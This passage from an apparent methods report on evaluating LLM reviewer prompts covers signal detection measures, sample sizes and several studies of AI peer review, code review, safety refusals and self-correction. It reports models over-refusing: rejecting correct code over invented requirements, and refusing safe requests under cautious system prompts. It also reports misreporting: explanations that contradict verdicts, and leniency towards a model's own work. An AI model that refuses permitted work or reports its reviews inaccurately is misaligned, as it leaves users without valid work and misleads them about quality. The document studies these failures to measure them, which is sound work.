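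Scoring errors of three or four percent hardly matter if they affect both prompts equally, but they may favor a prompt that produces longer reviews, because a lenient scorer has more text to match. People should therefore check a sample of scores from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced the review. In a small test they can check every score, as *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) did with its automatic grades.

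### Flags on clean copies

A paper can still contain other errors after the planted one is removed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a model had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. A tester who assumed those papers were clean would have counted these real errors as false alarms.

The opposite assumption is no safer. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether journal articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals. It is unlikely that nearly every article in a journal has a clear error.

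An adjudicator has to decide whether each flagged fault is real, false or impossible to settle. The adjudicator needs the full document and should not know which prompt produced the flag. If the fault is real, the tester can correct it in both copies and run them again, or leave that flag out of the false-alarm count. For short items such as the clinic summary, it takes less work to verify everything beforehand. That is rarely possible for a twenty-page paper, so adjudication becomes the part of the test that takes the most work.

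### A benchmark of AI peer reviewers

Zubeldia and colleagues carried out nearly all of these steps. They took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the training data of every model involved. They used one unaltered copy of each paper and three altered copies, each containing four errors: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general fault, such as a contradiction between sections. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error.

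The study is useful here because it used three prompts. The shortest is a one-sentence request for a referee report, written "as if you were a journal referee". A concise prompt of 471 words names the kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. The full structured prompt has 5,946 words and comes from Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewing system, which combines several models with programs that check calculations and retrieve cited papers.

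| Reviewer and prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False share of flags, astrophysics | False share of flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, concise | 52.5% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
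| GPT-5.5, concise | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, concise | 20.9% | 48.9% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, concise | 53.1% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, full | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
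| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The researchers also tested three outside reviewing systems. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, tested only on astrophysics, found 40.7% of the errors, and fewer than 9% of its flags were false. Two small open models built for reviewing papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field and had the highest shares of false flags of any system tested.

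Models found more errors with the full prompt than with the single sentence in every comparison, though the gain for GPT-5.5 on astrophysics was under one point. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts on the astrophysics papers with the full prompt and none with the single sentence, although it had the same tools both times. The comparison shows what thousands of words of instructions add to a role. It isn't evidence for role wording, since the one-sentence prompt already tells the model to act as a referee.

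The false shares are percentages of the flags that a reviewer raised on the unaltered copies. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, and 12 (9.2%) were false. With the full prompt it raised 69, and 9 (13.0%) were false. The false share rose while the number of false flags fell because the full prompt mostly cut general comments, which are seldom wrong. Neither percentage gives the false-alarm rate per item, which would require counting how many of the 15 papers drew at least one false flag.

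The adjudication of these flags is also the weakest part of the study, so the false shares are less trustworthy than the detection rates. GPT-4.1 first picked out the clear claims of error, so hedged complaints were not counted. Code then checked the claims about numbers, models compared the claims about citations with the cited papers, and three models judged the general comments. The judges' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 on planted errors but only 0.32 to 0.58 on general comments about unaltered papers, and no human checked the verdicts. Claims about mathematics went to Skepthical's own mathematics module, which is a concern because Skepthical is one of the systems compared and mathematics accounted for half of all the false flags.

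### How many items a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new prompt raises the hit rate from 12% to 22%, about the gain that Alharbi reported. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means that a real difference of that size would give a significant result four times out of five, while two equally good prompts would do so only one time in twenty.

If each prompt reviews different items, the number needed per prompt is approximately

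n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the 5% level and 80% power. The bracket is 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.277, and the squared difference is 0.01. This gives about 218 faulty items per prompt, or 436 altogether.

Giving both prompts the same items is more efficient. Some errors are easy for any reviewer to catch and some are nearly impossible to catch, and with shared items that variation largely cancels out. Only the errors that one prompt catches and the other misses affect the comparison. If the new prompt alone catches a share g of the errors and the old prompt alone catches a share l, the bracket in the formula becomes g + l − (g − l)². The net gain, g − l, is 10 points in every row of this table.

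| Caught only by the new prompt | Caught only by the old prompt | Shared items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% | 9.4% | 218 |
| 14% | 4% | 134 |
| 10% | 0% | 71 |

The top row assumes that success with one prompt is unrelated to success with the other. Even then, the tester has to build only 218 items instead of 436. Usually the two sets of results are more correlated than that. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one (median ratio 2.15). Kotawala also warns against adjusting the output of an ordinary sample-size calculator by hand, because multiplying the per-group figure from some common tools by one minus the correlation gives only about half the correct number.

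Clean items need their own sample-size calculation. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10% would take about 432 clean items per prompt if each prompt is tested on different items. A test large enough to show a gain in hits can easily be too small to show an accompanying rise in false alarms.

These numbers are valid only if every item is independent, and several errors in one document may not be. A model may miss every error in a paper that is badly written or on an unfamiliar topic. The usual correction divides the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of errors per document and r is the correlation between their results. With 22 papers, ten errors in each and a correlation of 0.1, the 220 errors provide only as much information as about 116 independent ones.

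The loss is sometimes small. In the astrophysics half of the peer-review benchmark, Zubeldia and colleagues found that detections within a paper varied almost as if they were independent. A blatant error also didn't measurably distract reviewers from the others in the same copy. But every altered copy contained four errors, so the study can't show how often reviewers would have detected a lone error. Using one error per copy, spread over many documents, avoids both correlated detections and distraction between errors.

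A model's answer can vary from run to run, so it is useful to run a prompt several times on each item. But *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated runs as independent items makes a result look more precise than it is. When Mahmud drew five verdicts per module from three models, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. With agreement that high, five runs on 100 items give little more information than one. Averaging the runs for each item before comparing the items avoids overstating the precision. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of runs, so a tester can work out whether more of them would help.

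A test of role wording should also try several phrasings of the role, such as "critical reviewer", "senior auditor" and "journal referee", and several phrasings of the neutral request. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors with the concise prompt and 61.3% with the full one, so a tester's conclusion about whether detailed instructions help that model could depend on which prompt they tried. Three of Mahmud's models gained 8 points of accuracy on average when they had to write the reason before the verdict, which is another reason to keep the output format fixed. If only one phrasing of the role beats the neutral requests, the result is evidence about that phrasing but only weak evidence about roles in general.

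## Telling better detection from a greater readiness to flag

Hits and false alarms often rise together, and when they do, the counts alone don't show whether a prompt improved detection. In the invented clinic test, the auditor role added six hits and three false alarms, which could mean better detection or only a greater readiness to flag. Testers can use signal detection theory to distinguish the two.

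### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of apparent evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average, but the amounts vary, so some clean items look worse than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags each item whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

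d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The inverse normal function, z, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence from faulty items and the average from clean ones. When d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell faulty items from clean ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for flagging relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards flagging, and a positive c means it leans towards letting work pass.

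For the neutral request, H is 0.40 and F is 0.10. Their z values are −0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.03 and c is 0.77. The table lists the same calculations for other rows of the two invented clinic tests.

| Request | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 20 | 5 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Readier to flag everything | 35 | 15 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Better separation | 35 | 5 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
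| Auditor role alone | 26 | 8 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| Check instruction alone | 35 | 6 | 1.70 | 0.33 |
| Role and check together | 36 | 9 | 1.50 | 0.17 |

The auditor role produces six more hits but barely changes d′, so a lower threshold for flagging explains all of them. The check instruction raises d′ by two thirds. Adding the role to the check instruction makes the model more ready to flag and, if anything, slightly worse at telling the summaries apart.

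In the row for better separation, c falls even though the false-alarm rate stays the same. The threshold is still 1.28 standard deviations above the average clean summary, but the faulty summaries now lie further out, which moves the midpoint between the two groups. So when d′ also changes, a change in c isn't enough to show that a model has become readier to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the better guide.

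These values are also imprecise. With 50 items of each kind, a d′ between 1 and 2 has a standard error of about 0.3, so the drop from 1.70 to 1.50 could easily be chance. A tester can estimate the uncertainty of the difference in d′ between two prompts by resampling the test items with replacement a few thousand times and recalculating both values each time. Each item's results under the two prompts should stay together.

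The distinction matters in practice because poor detection and reluctance to flag need different remedies. In 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists were classifying the same X-rays differently, partly because, as Stanislaw and Todorov recount, they had different criteria. The remedy was to examine every image with a low threshold, then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. Anthropic similarly suggests that a reviewer report every finding and leave the filtering to a later step. This would not help a reviewer that can't detect the faults.

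The choice of clean items affects what the criterion measures. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work and recommends placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors. For the clinic, a correct summary with an unusually large difference in attendance would be a good clean item.

The formulas suit short items that each get one verdict. They fit reviews of long papers badly, because a hit requires the reviewer to name one particular error, while a false alarm can come from anywhere in the document. Suppose a reviewer names the planted error in 60% of the faulty papers and makes at least one false claim about 80% of the clean ones. Its d′ would be −0.59, which normally indicates performance worse than guessing, even though guessing would almost never identify a specific error in a long paper. For long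 documents, a tester can report the hit rate and the average number of false flags per clean copy, or ask for a verdict on each of several marked passages and apply the formulas to those.

### When the formulas break down

If a reviewer flags every faulty item, H is 1, z(H) is infinite, and so is d′. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction. It adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of faulty items and the number of clean items. Its advocates apply it to every result, extreme or not, so that all conditions are treated the same. In the clinic table, it would lower each d′ by a few hundredths.

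The correction makes d′ finite, but it can't recover the true value. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, simulated observers whose true d′ was known and compared this log-linear correction with one that adjusts only rates of exactly 0 or 1. The log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true value, but their average was always too low. With both corrections, the error grew as the observer became readier to say yes. For observers with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the other correction gave an average estimate of 0.56 after 100 trials. A prompt that makes a model flag nearly everything can therefore appear to lower its sensitivity when it has only pushed the hit rate to its ceiling.

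The second weakness is that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence from faulty items and the evidence from clean items both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Planted errors that range from subtle to blatant might well give more varied evidence than clean items do. Suppose that clean items average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and faulty items average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.6. A reviewer with a threshold of 1.5 would flag 62% of the faulty items and 7% of the clean ones, for a d′ of 1.81. If it lowered the threshold to 0, it would flag 89% and 50%, for a d′ of 1.25. This drop would look like a large loss of sensitivity, even though the evidence is the same in both cases. Researchers can't detect this problem from yes-or-no verdicts, because each prompt supplies only one pair of rates.

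### Graded ratings and AUROC

Graded ratings avoid much of this trouble. The tester asks the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each item is to contain an error, instead of giving a verdict. Each cut-off on that scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Plotting these against each other produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

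Suppose a model gives four faulty summaries ratings of 90, 70, 60 and 20, and four clean ones ratings of 50, 30, 20 and 10. Of the 16 pairs of a faulty and a clean summary, the faulty one has the higher rating in 13 and ties in one, so the AUROC is 13.5/16, or 0.84. If a harsher prompt adds 10 points to every rating, a tester who counts anything above 55 as a flag would see a new false alarm, because the clean summary rated 50 has moved to 60. The AUROC would still be 0.84, because the order of the ratings is the same.

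If the equal-variance assumption does hold, the two measures convert directly:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative function, the reverse of z. A d′ of 1.03 corresponds to 0.77, and 1.81 corresponds to 0.90. The AUROC is the better choice when hits or false alarms are close to 0 or 100%, when faulty items vary much more than clean ones, or when users will set their own cut-off later.

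The AUROC is useful only when the ratings vary, however. A reviewer that rates nearly every document 95, much as Overton's grader first gave nearly full marks for coherence, would leave the tester almost no usable cut-offs. With only a few distinct ratings, joining the points of the curve by straight lines also underestimates the area. And because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, two prompts can have the same AUROC while one gives users many more false alarms, so testers should also report the hit and false-alarm rates at the cut-off people will use.

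### Verdicts, explanations and fixes in code review

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen took more than 700 small programming tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). For each task, they paired a correct program with a buggy one. Five models judged every program from the code and a written requirement, without running anything. The shortest of the three prompts asked only whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for a brief explanation. The third, the "full" prompt, asked for the verdict first, followed by an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

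The study's labels are the reverse of those in this report. It counts accepted code as "positive", so its false positives are buggy programs that a model accepted, which are misses for a reviewer. Its false negatives are correct programs that a model rejected, which are false alarms.

GPT-4o's results on the 164 HumanEval pairs show how much the conversion matters. With the shortest prompt, it accepted 4 buggy programs and rejected 43 correct ones. With the full prompt, it accepted no buggy programs and rejected 120 correct ones. After the log-linear correction, the shortest prompt gives

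H = 160.5/165 = 0.973, F = 43.5/165 = 0.264

d′ = 1.92 − (−0.63) = 2.55, c = −½(1.92 − 0.63) = −0.65

and the full prompt gives

H = 164.5/165 = 0.997, F = 120.5/165 = 0.730

d′ = 2.74 − 0.61 = 2.13, c = −½(2.74 + 0.61) = −1.68

The prompt asking for a verdict and an explanation falls between the other two, with 96 correct programs rejected, a d′ of 2.53 and a c of −1.48. Most of the shift therefore came with the request to explain rather than the request for a fix.

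The same calculation for all five models, with counts worked out from the published percentages, compares the shortest prompt with the full one.

| Model | Buggy programs rejected (of 164) | Correct programs rejected (of 164) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 160 → 164 | 43 → 120 | 2.55 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.68 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 160 → 163 | 43 → 59 | 2.55 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 150 → 155 | 42 → 56 | 2.00 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.58 |
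| Mistral Small 3.1 | 153 → 156 | 59 → 80 | 1.83 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 136 → 154 | 94 → 138 | 0.76 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.26 |

With the full prompt, all five models caught more bugs, but c also fell for all five, meaning that they flagged programs more readily. d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes buggy programs from correct ones, rose for one model, fell for three and hardly changed for Gemini. A test with only buggy programs would have shown an improvement for every model because it could not have measured false alarms.

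GPT-4o's fall in d′ is weak evidence that the model became worse at telling buggy code from correct code. If its sensitivity had stayed at 2.55 while it rejected 73% of the correct programs, it should have missed about one buggy program in 1,300. In a sample of 164 buggy programs, it would then have missed none about 88% of the time, and the calculation would have given a d′ of 2.13 even though sensitivity hadn't changed. The evidence for a criterion shift doesn't have this weakness, because it rests mainly on 77 additional false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in compliance checking, where hits stayed near 100% while false alarms rose.

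Claude's rise from 2.55 to 2.72 is even more fragile, because it depends on the number of buggy programs accepted falling from 4 to 1. If Claude had accepted 2, d′ would have been 2.52. When a model rejects nearly all the buggy programs, z is so steep that one buggy program can affect d′ more than a dozen correct ones. Jin and Chen ran the full prompt again for a later experiment, and this time Claude accepted 1.9% of the buggy programs and rejected 46.0% of the correct ones, for a d′ of about 2.1. GPT-4o's repeat gave 2.20, close to its first result. The full prompt probably made both models readier to reject code, but these data can't settle how it affected their sensitivity. Bugs hard enough for the models to miss perhaps a third of the time would have made a better test.

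Results on the other benchmarks are mostly similar. On MBPP, the number of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected rose from 184 to 451. But asking Mistral Small for an explanation alone made it more lenient on HumanEval, where it accepted 24 buggy programs instead of 11 and rejected 51 correct ones instead of 59. On QuixBugs, which has only 40 pairs, the full prompt made Llama worse on both kinds of program, as it rejected more correct ones (77.5%, up from 52.5%) and slightly fewer buggy ones.

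The study shows that the requested output can move the model's criterion a long way. In the full prompt, the verdict comes before the explanation and the fix, so writing them cannot have informed it. Apparently, the instruction to justify and repair whatever it rejected was enough to move the criterion. The study does not measure the effect of a role, because the three prompts are supposed to differ only in the output they request, although the printed template for the full prompt opens by telling the model that it is a senior software engineer specialising in code review.

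The models' explanations support this reading. In almost half of their 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected code that the explanation described as acceptable. Even when it correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program with the full prompt, it named the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time, though it described the right symptom 98.2% of the time. If a hit also required naming the right type of bug, GPT-4o's hit rate would no longer be near 100%.

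Jin and Chen then added a step that ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed the tests, the step usually overturned the rejection. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, this reduced rejections of correct code from 70.7% to 23.2%, with 3 buggy programs accepted. GPT-4o had done almost as well with the shortest prompt, accepting 4 buggy programs and rejecting 26.2% of correct ones. Claude improved more, rejecting only 8.7% of correct programs and accepting 3.1% of buggy ones. Running code gives a reviewer new evidence, so it is a more promising way to raise sensitivity than asking for a longer answer. But the improvement should be smaller for a programmer with weaker tests, because the tests here included the benchmark's own, which also define what counts as correct.

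The wording of the question can also bias the results, though this is a smaller problem. Some models may prefer one answer word, and answering "no" to "Does the code meet the requirement?" flags the code. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They also gave 16 of the models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16, the apparent reluctance to recommend the tool came almost entirely from a preference for "no". A reviewer with that preference would seem strict when asked whether the code is correct and lenient when asked whether it has a bug. Asking half the questions each way reveals the preference. This preference can't explain the shifts between Jin and Chen's prompts, because they all ask the question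 the same way round.

### System prompts and refusals

The broadest comparison of system prompts using these measures tested refusals, not the detection of errors in work. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether 13 models refused unsafe requests and answered safe ones. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

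It used eight kinds of system prompt, each setting a different priority. One kind told the model to answer directly when possible, another to put safety first and refuse harmful requests, and others to ask about unclear requests or to answer only when the evidence was sufficient. Each kind had three levels of explicitness, from a vague phrase to detailed conditions with a rule for uncertain cases, and each level had three wordings.

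The kind of prompt had a much larger effect on the criterion (c) than on sensitivity (d′). Partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside variation due to the other factors, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. Average c fell from 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and c fell in all 13 models. Making the prompts more explicit also lowered average c, from 0.506 to 0.363, but did not significantly change d′, which is discouraging for anyone who expects a longer, firmer reviewer prompt to improve judgement. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt for both measures.

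The effect on sensitivity was small but statistically significant. The average d′ was 2.46 with the answering prompts, 2.28 with those that asked for clarification and 2.25 with those that stressed evidence. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which treated every response other than a refusal, including a clarifying question, as a failure to refuse. A model that recognised a dangerous request and asked what the user intended would therefore count as having missed it, and some of these prompts told models to ask such questions.

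The scoring has other limits. Llama 3.1 8B classified the responses without seeing the requests, and its final labels matched one human rater's on 72 of 105 responses. Most disagreements involved responses that offered a safe alternative, which the calculation also counts as non-refusals.

The evidence on current models is also thin. Ten open models answered 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 each. When Gupta and Tanwisuth limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the criterion effect was still larger, at 0.215 against 0.060. But only 8 of those requests were unsafe, so each wording's hit rate could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points. The larger sample from the open models gave a firmer result, 0.360 against 0.063.

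Most of these prompts set priorities, so they resemble "be strict" or "you are a cautious auditor" more than "recalculate every difference". It would not be surprising if role wording had similar effects on reviewing. The result gives much less reason to doubt check instructions, because they can make a model do a comparison it would have skipped, whereas a model that reads a request for dangerous help already has the relevant evidence in the request.

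### Settings that move both

We can't safely assume that telling a model to "be strict" changes its criterion, or that giving it a checklist changes its sensitivity. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a similar assumption about temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, and found it wrong. Before collecting data, Cacioli registered the prediction that temperature would shift the criterion and leave sensitivity alone, much as a change in rewards does in experiments with people.

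Three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave 168,000 answers to factual questions across seven temperatures. The study used the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the measure of evidence, and defined sensitivity as how well that probability separated right answers from wrong ones. The results therefore concern confidence in answers, not flagging errors. As the temperature rose, the criterion shifted as predicted, but sensitivity also increased, with AUROC 0.07 to 0.15 higher at the highest temperature than at the lowest.

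The models did not become more knowledgeable as the temperature rose, and one model's share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. In experiments with people, the stimulus stays the same when the rewards change, but a new temperature changes the answers the model is judging. Higher temperatures also spread the probabilities out, which separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. A reviewer prompt could cause a similar problem if it makes a model write a different analysis before its verdict. The verdict then rests on different evidence, so the measures of detection and readiness to flag can both change.

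Cacioli also tried system prompts meant to make models bolder or more cautious, but they didn't shift the criterion in the orderly way one would expect. With the cautious prompt, two models declined to answer 8.0% and 10.6% of the questions, their criterion moved by at most 0.11, and their sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. A prompt that seems only to ask for caution can apparently make a model's judgements slightly worse. The study also found unequal variances in all 42 of its conditions, with the ratio of the two standard deviations between 0.52 and 0.84 in the main results, where 1 would mean equal. The equal-variance assumption behind d′ therefore deserves some doubt in reviewing too, although these particular ratios come from trivia questions and can't be applied to planted errors.

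Dong and colleagues moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity by steering the models, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to their internal states. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion. Most people who write reviewer prompts can change only the text, not the model's internal states, so they have to measure both sensitivity and the criterion each time.

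### Reading the results

The table applies to tests in which the model reviewed the same faulty and clean items under both prompts. "Unchanged" means that any difference was too small for the test to detect, and a small test may miss even a large difference.

| Hits | False alarms | Most likely meaning | Before accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | The reviewer separates faulty from clean work better. | Confirm that the hits name the right fault. |
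| Rise | Unchanged | It separates them better. | If there are almost no false alarms under either prompt, it may only be readier to flag. Add harder clean items. |
| Rise | Rise | It is readier to flag. | Compare d′ or AUROC to see whether separation changed as well. |
| Unchanged | Fall | It separates them better. | If hits are near 100% under both prompts, it may only be less ready to flag. Add harder errors. |
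| Unchanged | Unchanged | The instruction had no measurable effect on detection, though the tone may differ. | Check that the test had enough items to detect a useful change. |
| Unchanged | Rise | It separates them worse. | If hits are near 100% under both prompts, it may only be readier to flag. |
| Fall | Fall | It is less ready to flag. | Compare d′ or AUROC, and check whether it still mentions the errors as minor remarks. |
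| Fall | Unchanged | It separates them worse. | If there are almost no false alarms under either prompt, it may only be less ready to flag. |
| Fall | Rise | It separates them worse. | Check for reversed labels or a misread output format, then drop the instruction. |

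## Testing whether a model goes easy on its own work

In most of the tests so far, the model reviewed text that a tester had pasted in. But people often have a model write a draft and then, in the same conversation, tell it to act as a critical reviewer of that draft. A reviewer instruction that works well on pasted text might work less well on the model's own draft, because the model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make or judge its own work more leniently.

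### Three meanings of "its own work"

Suppose the model wrote the clinic summary itself, including the wrong figure of 25 percentage points. Its review could then depend on whether it actually wrote the text, whether the prompt says it did, and whether the text appears in an assistant message. These conditions occur together in ordinary use, so a test has to vary them one at a time.

| What the tester varies | Example | What stays the same |
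|---|---|---|
| Real author | The reviewing model wrote the summary, or another model did | Stated author and placement |
| Stated author | "You wrote this summary" or "A colleague wrote this summary" | Text and placement |
| Placement | The summary is in an assistant message or a user message | Text and stated author |

The stated author and the placement are easy to vary without changing the summary. The real author is harder to vary, because a different author normally produces a different text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had several models rate their own work and each other's. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum post of the same name, which summarises the study, proposed a way to analyse such ratings that accounts for some models writing better than others.

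Suppose model A gives its own summaries an average of 6.5 out of 10 and B's summaries 7, while model B gives its own 8.5 and A's 7. B may write better summaries and rate more generously, which would make A look hard on itself and B look very biased. The models' ratings of their own work average 7.5, and their ratings of each other's work average 7. If quality and generosity each add a fixed amount to the ratings, they cancel out when these averages are compared, and the half-point difference is leniency towards the models' own work.

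The test also needs items without faults. They show whether leniency raises all ratings equally, which changes only the criterion, or mainly raises the ratings of faulty work, which lowers sensitivity.

### Freshly generated work and fixed examples

Fixed examples, such as text a tester inserts into an assistant message, are convenient because every model reviews the same errors. Researchers call a test on such examples off-policy. In an on-policy test, the model reviews something it has just generated. The two kinds of test can give different results for at least three reasons.

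A model may miss its own mistake for the same reason it made it. If it wrote 25 because it misread the 60% as 50%, it may misread the figure again when it checks. A planted 25 may not involve anything the model tends to get wrong. Repeating the misreading would lower detection even in a new conversation with no sign of who wrote the summary, so a tester shouldn't count it as leniency.

The planted text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Khullar and colleagues found much less leniency when they put another model's work in the assistant message, and they suggest that models in some way recognise their own answers. Freshly generated work also often comes with the conversation that produced it, which may contain the faulty reasoning as well as the faulty result.

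Real errors also differ from model to model. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. A low rate of self-correction could therefore mean that a model goes easy on itself, or only that its errors are hard to fix.

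Fixed examples avoid that problem. If a model corrects an error in someone else's text but leaves the same error in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. Each item had a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In one version, the user message contained both. In the other, the user message contained only the question, and Tsui put the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The score was the share of items the model ended up answering correctly.

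The items came from three sets: trivial questions, school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error, and harder problems with errors that a model had actually made. In a third version, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The table gives average accuracy across the models.

| Items | Error in the user message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
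|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the difference between the first two columns as a "blind spot" of 64.5%. This is a relative loss, not a difference in percentage points:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user message)

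For school mathematics, the averages in the table give 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 79%. Tsui calculated the figure for each model and set of items, and the average was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less.

The effect of "Wait" is relevant to reviewer prompts because the word gives no information about where the error is or what kind of error to look for. The models already had what they needed to fix most of these errors, which weakens the argument that an instruction must add information to improve detection. But every item contained an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would have made a model abandon a correct answer.

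The training data may explain the gap. In the instruction data that Tsui examined for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning-model text reduced its gap by 76.0%. Tsui also reduced the gap without changing the text, by shifting the same model's internal states towards the pattern they show for a user's error. This raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user message.

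Reasoning models had small or negative gaps, so 64.5% is not a reliable estimate for the strongest models of late 2026. Among closed models, the gap was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The benchmark also differs from reviewing because neither version asked the model to check anything. When the error was in the user message, the model began a new reply, but when the error was in its own reply, it was partway through that reply and could stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the message role from that of starting a new turn.

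The results were much weaker for mistakes that models had made themselves. Tsui took errors that small models had left uncorrected and presented them to the same models in a user message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors a model could have caught. Even this may be too high, because a second attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds no matter where the first attempt appears.

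### A mathematical account of the gap

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a theory of why the gap exists. They treat an error in the model's own text as a small disturbance to its internal states, which later steps either shrink or magnify. A matrix J describes how a small change in the state before one step alters the state after it. Multiplying the matrices for all T steps gives the effect of the whole sequence:

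F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

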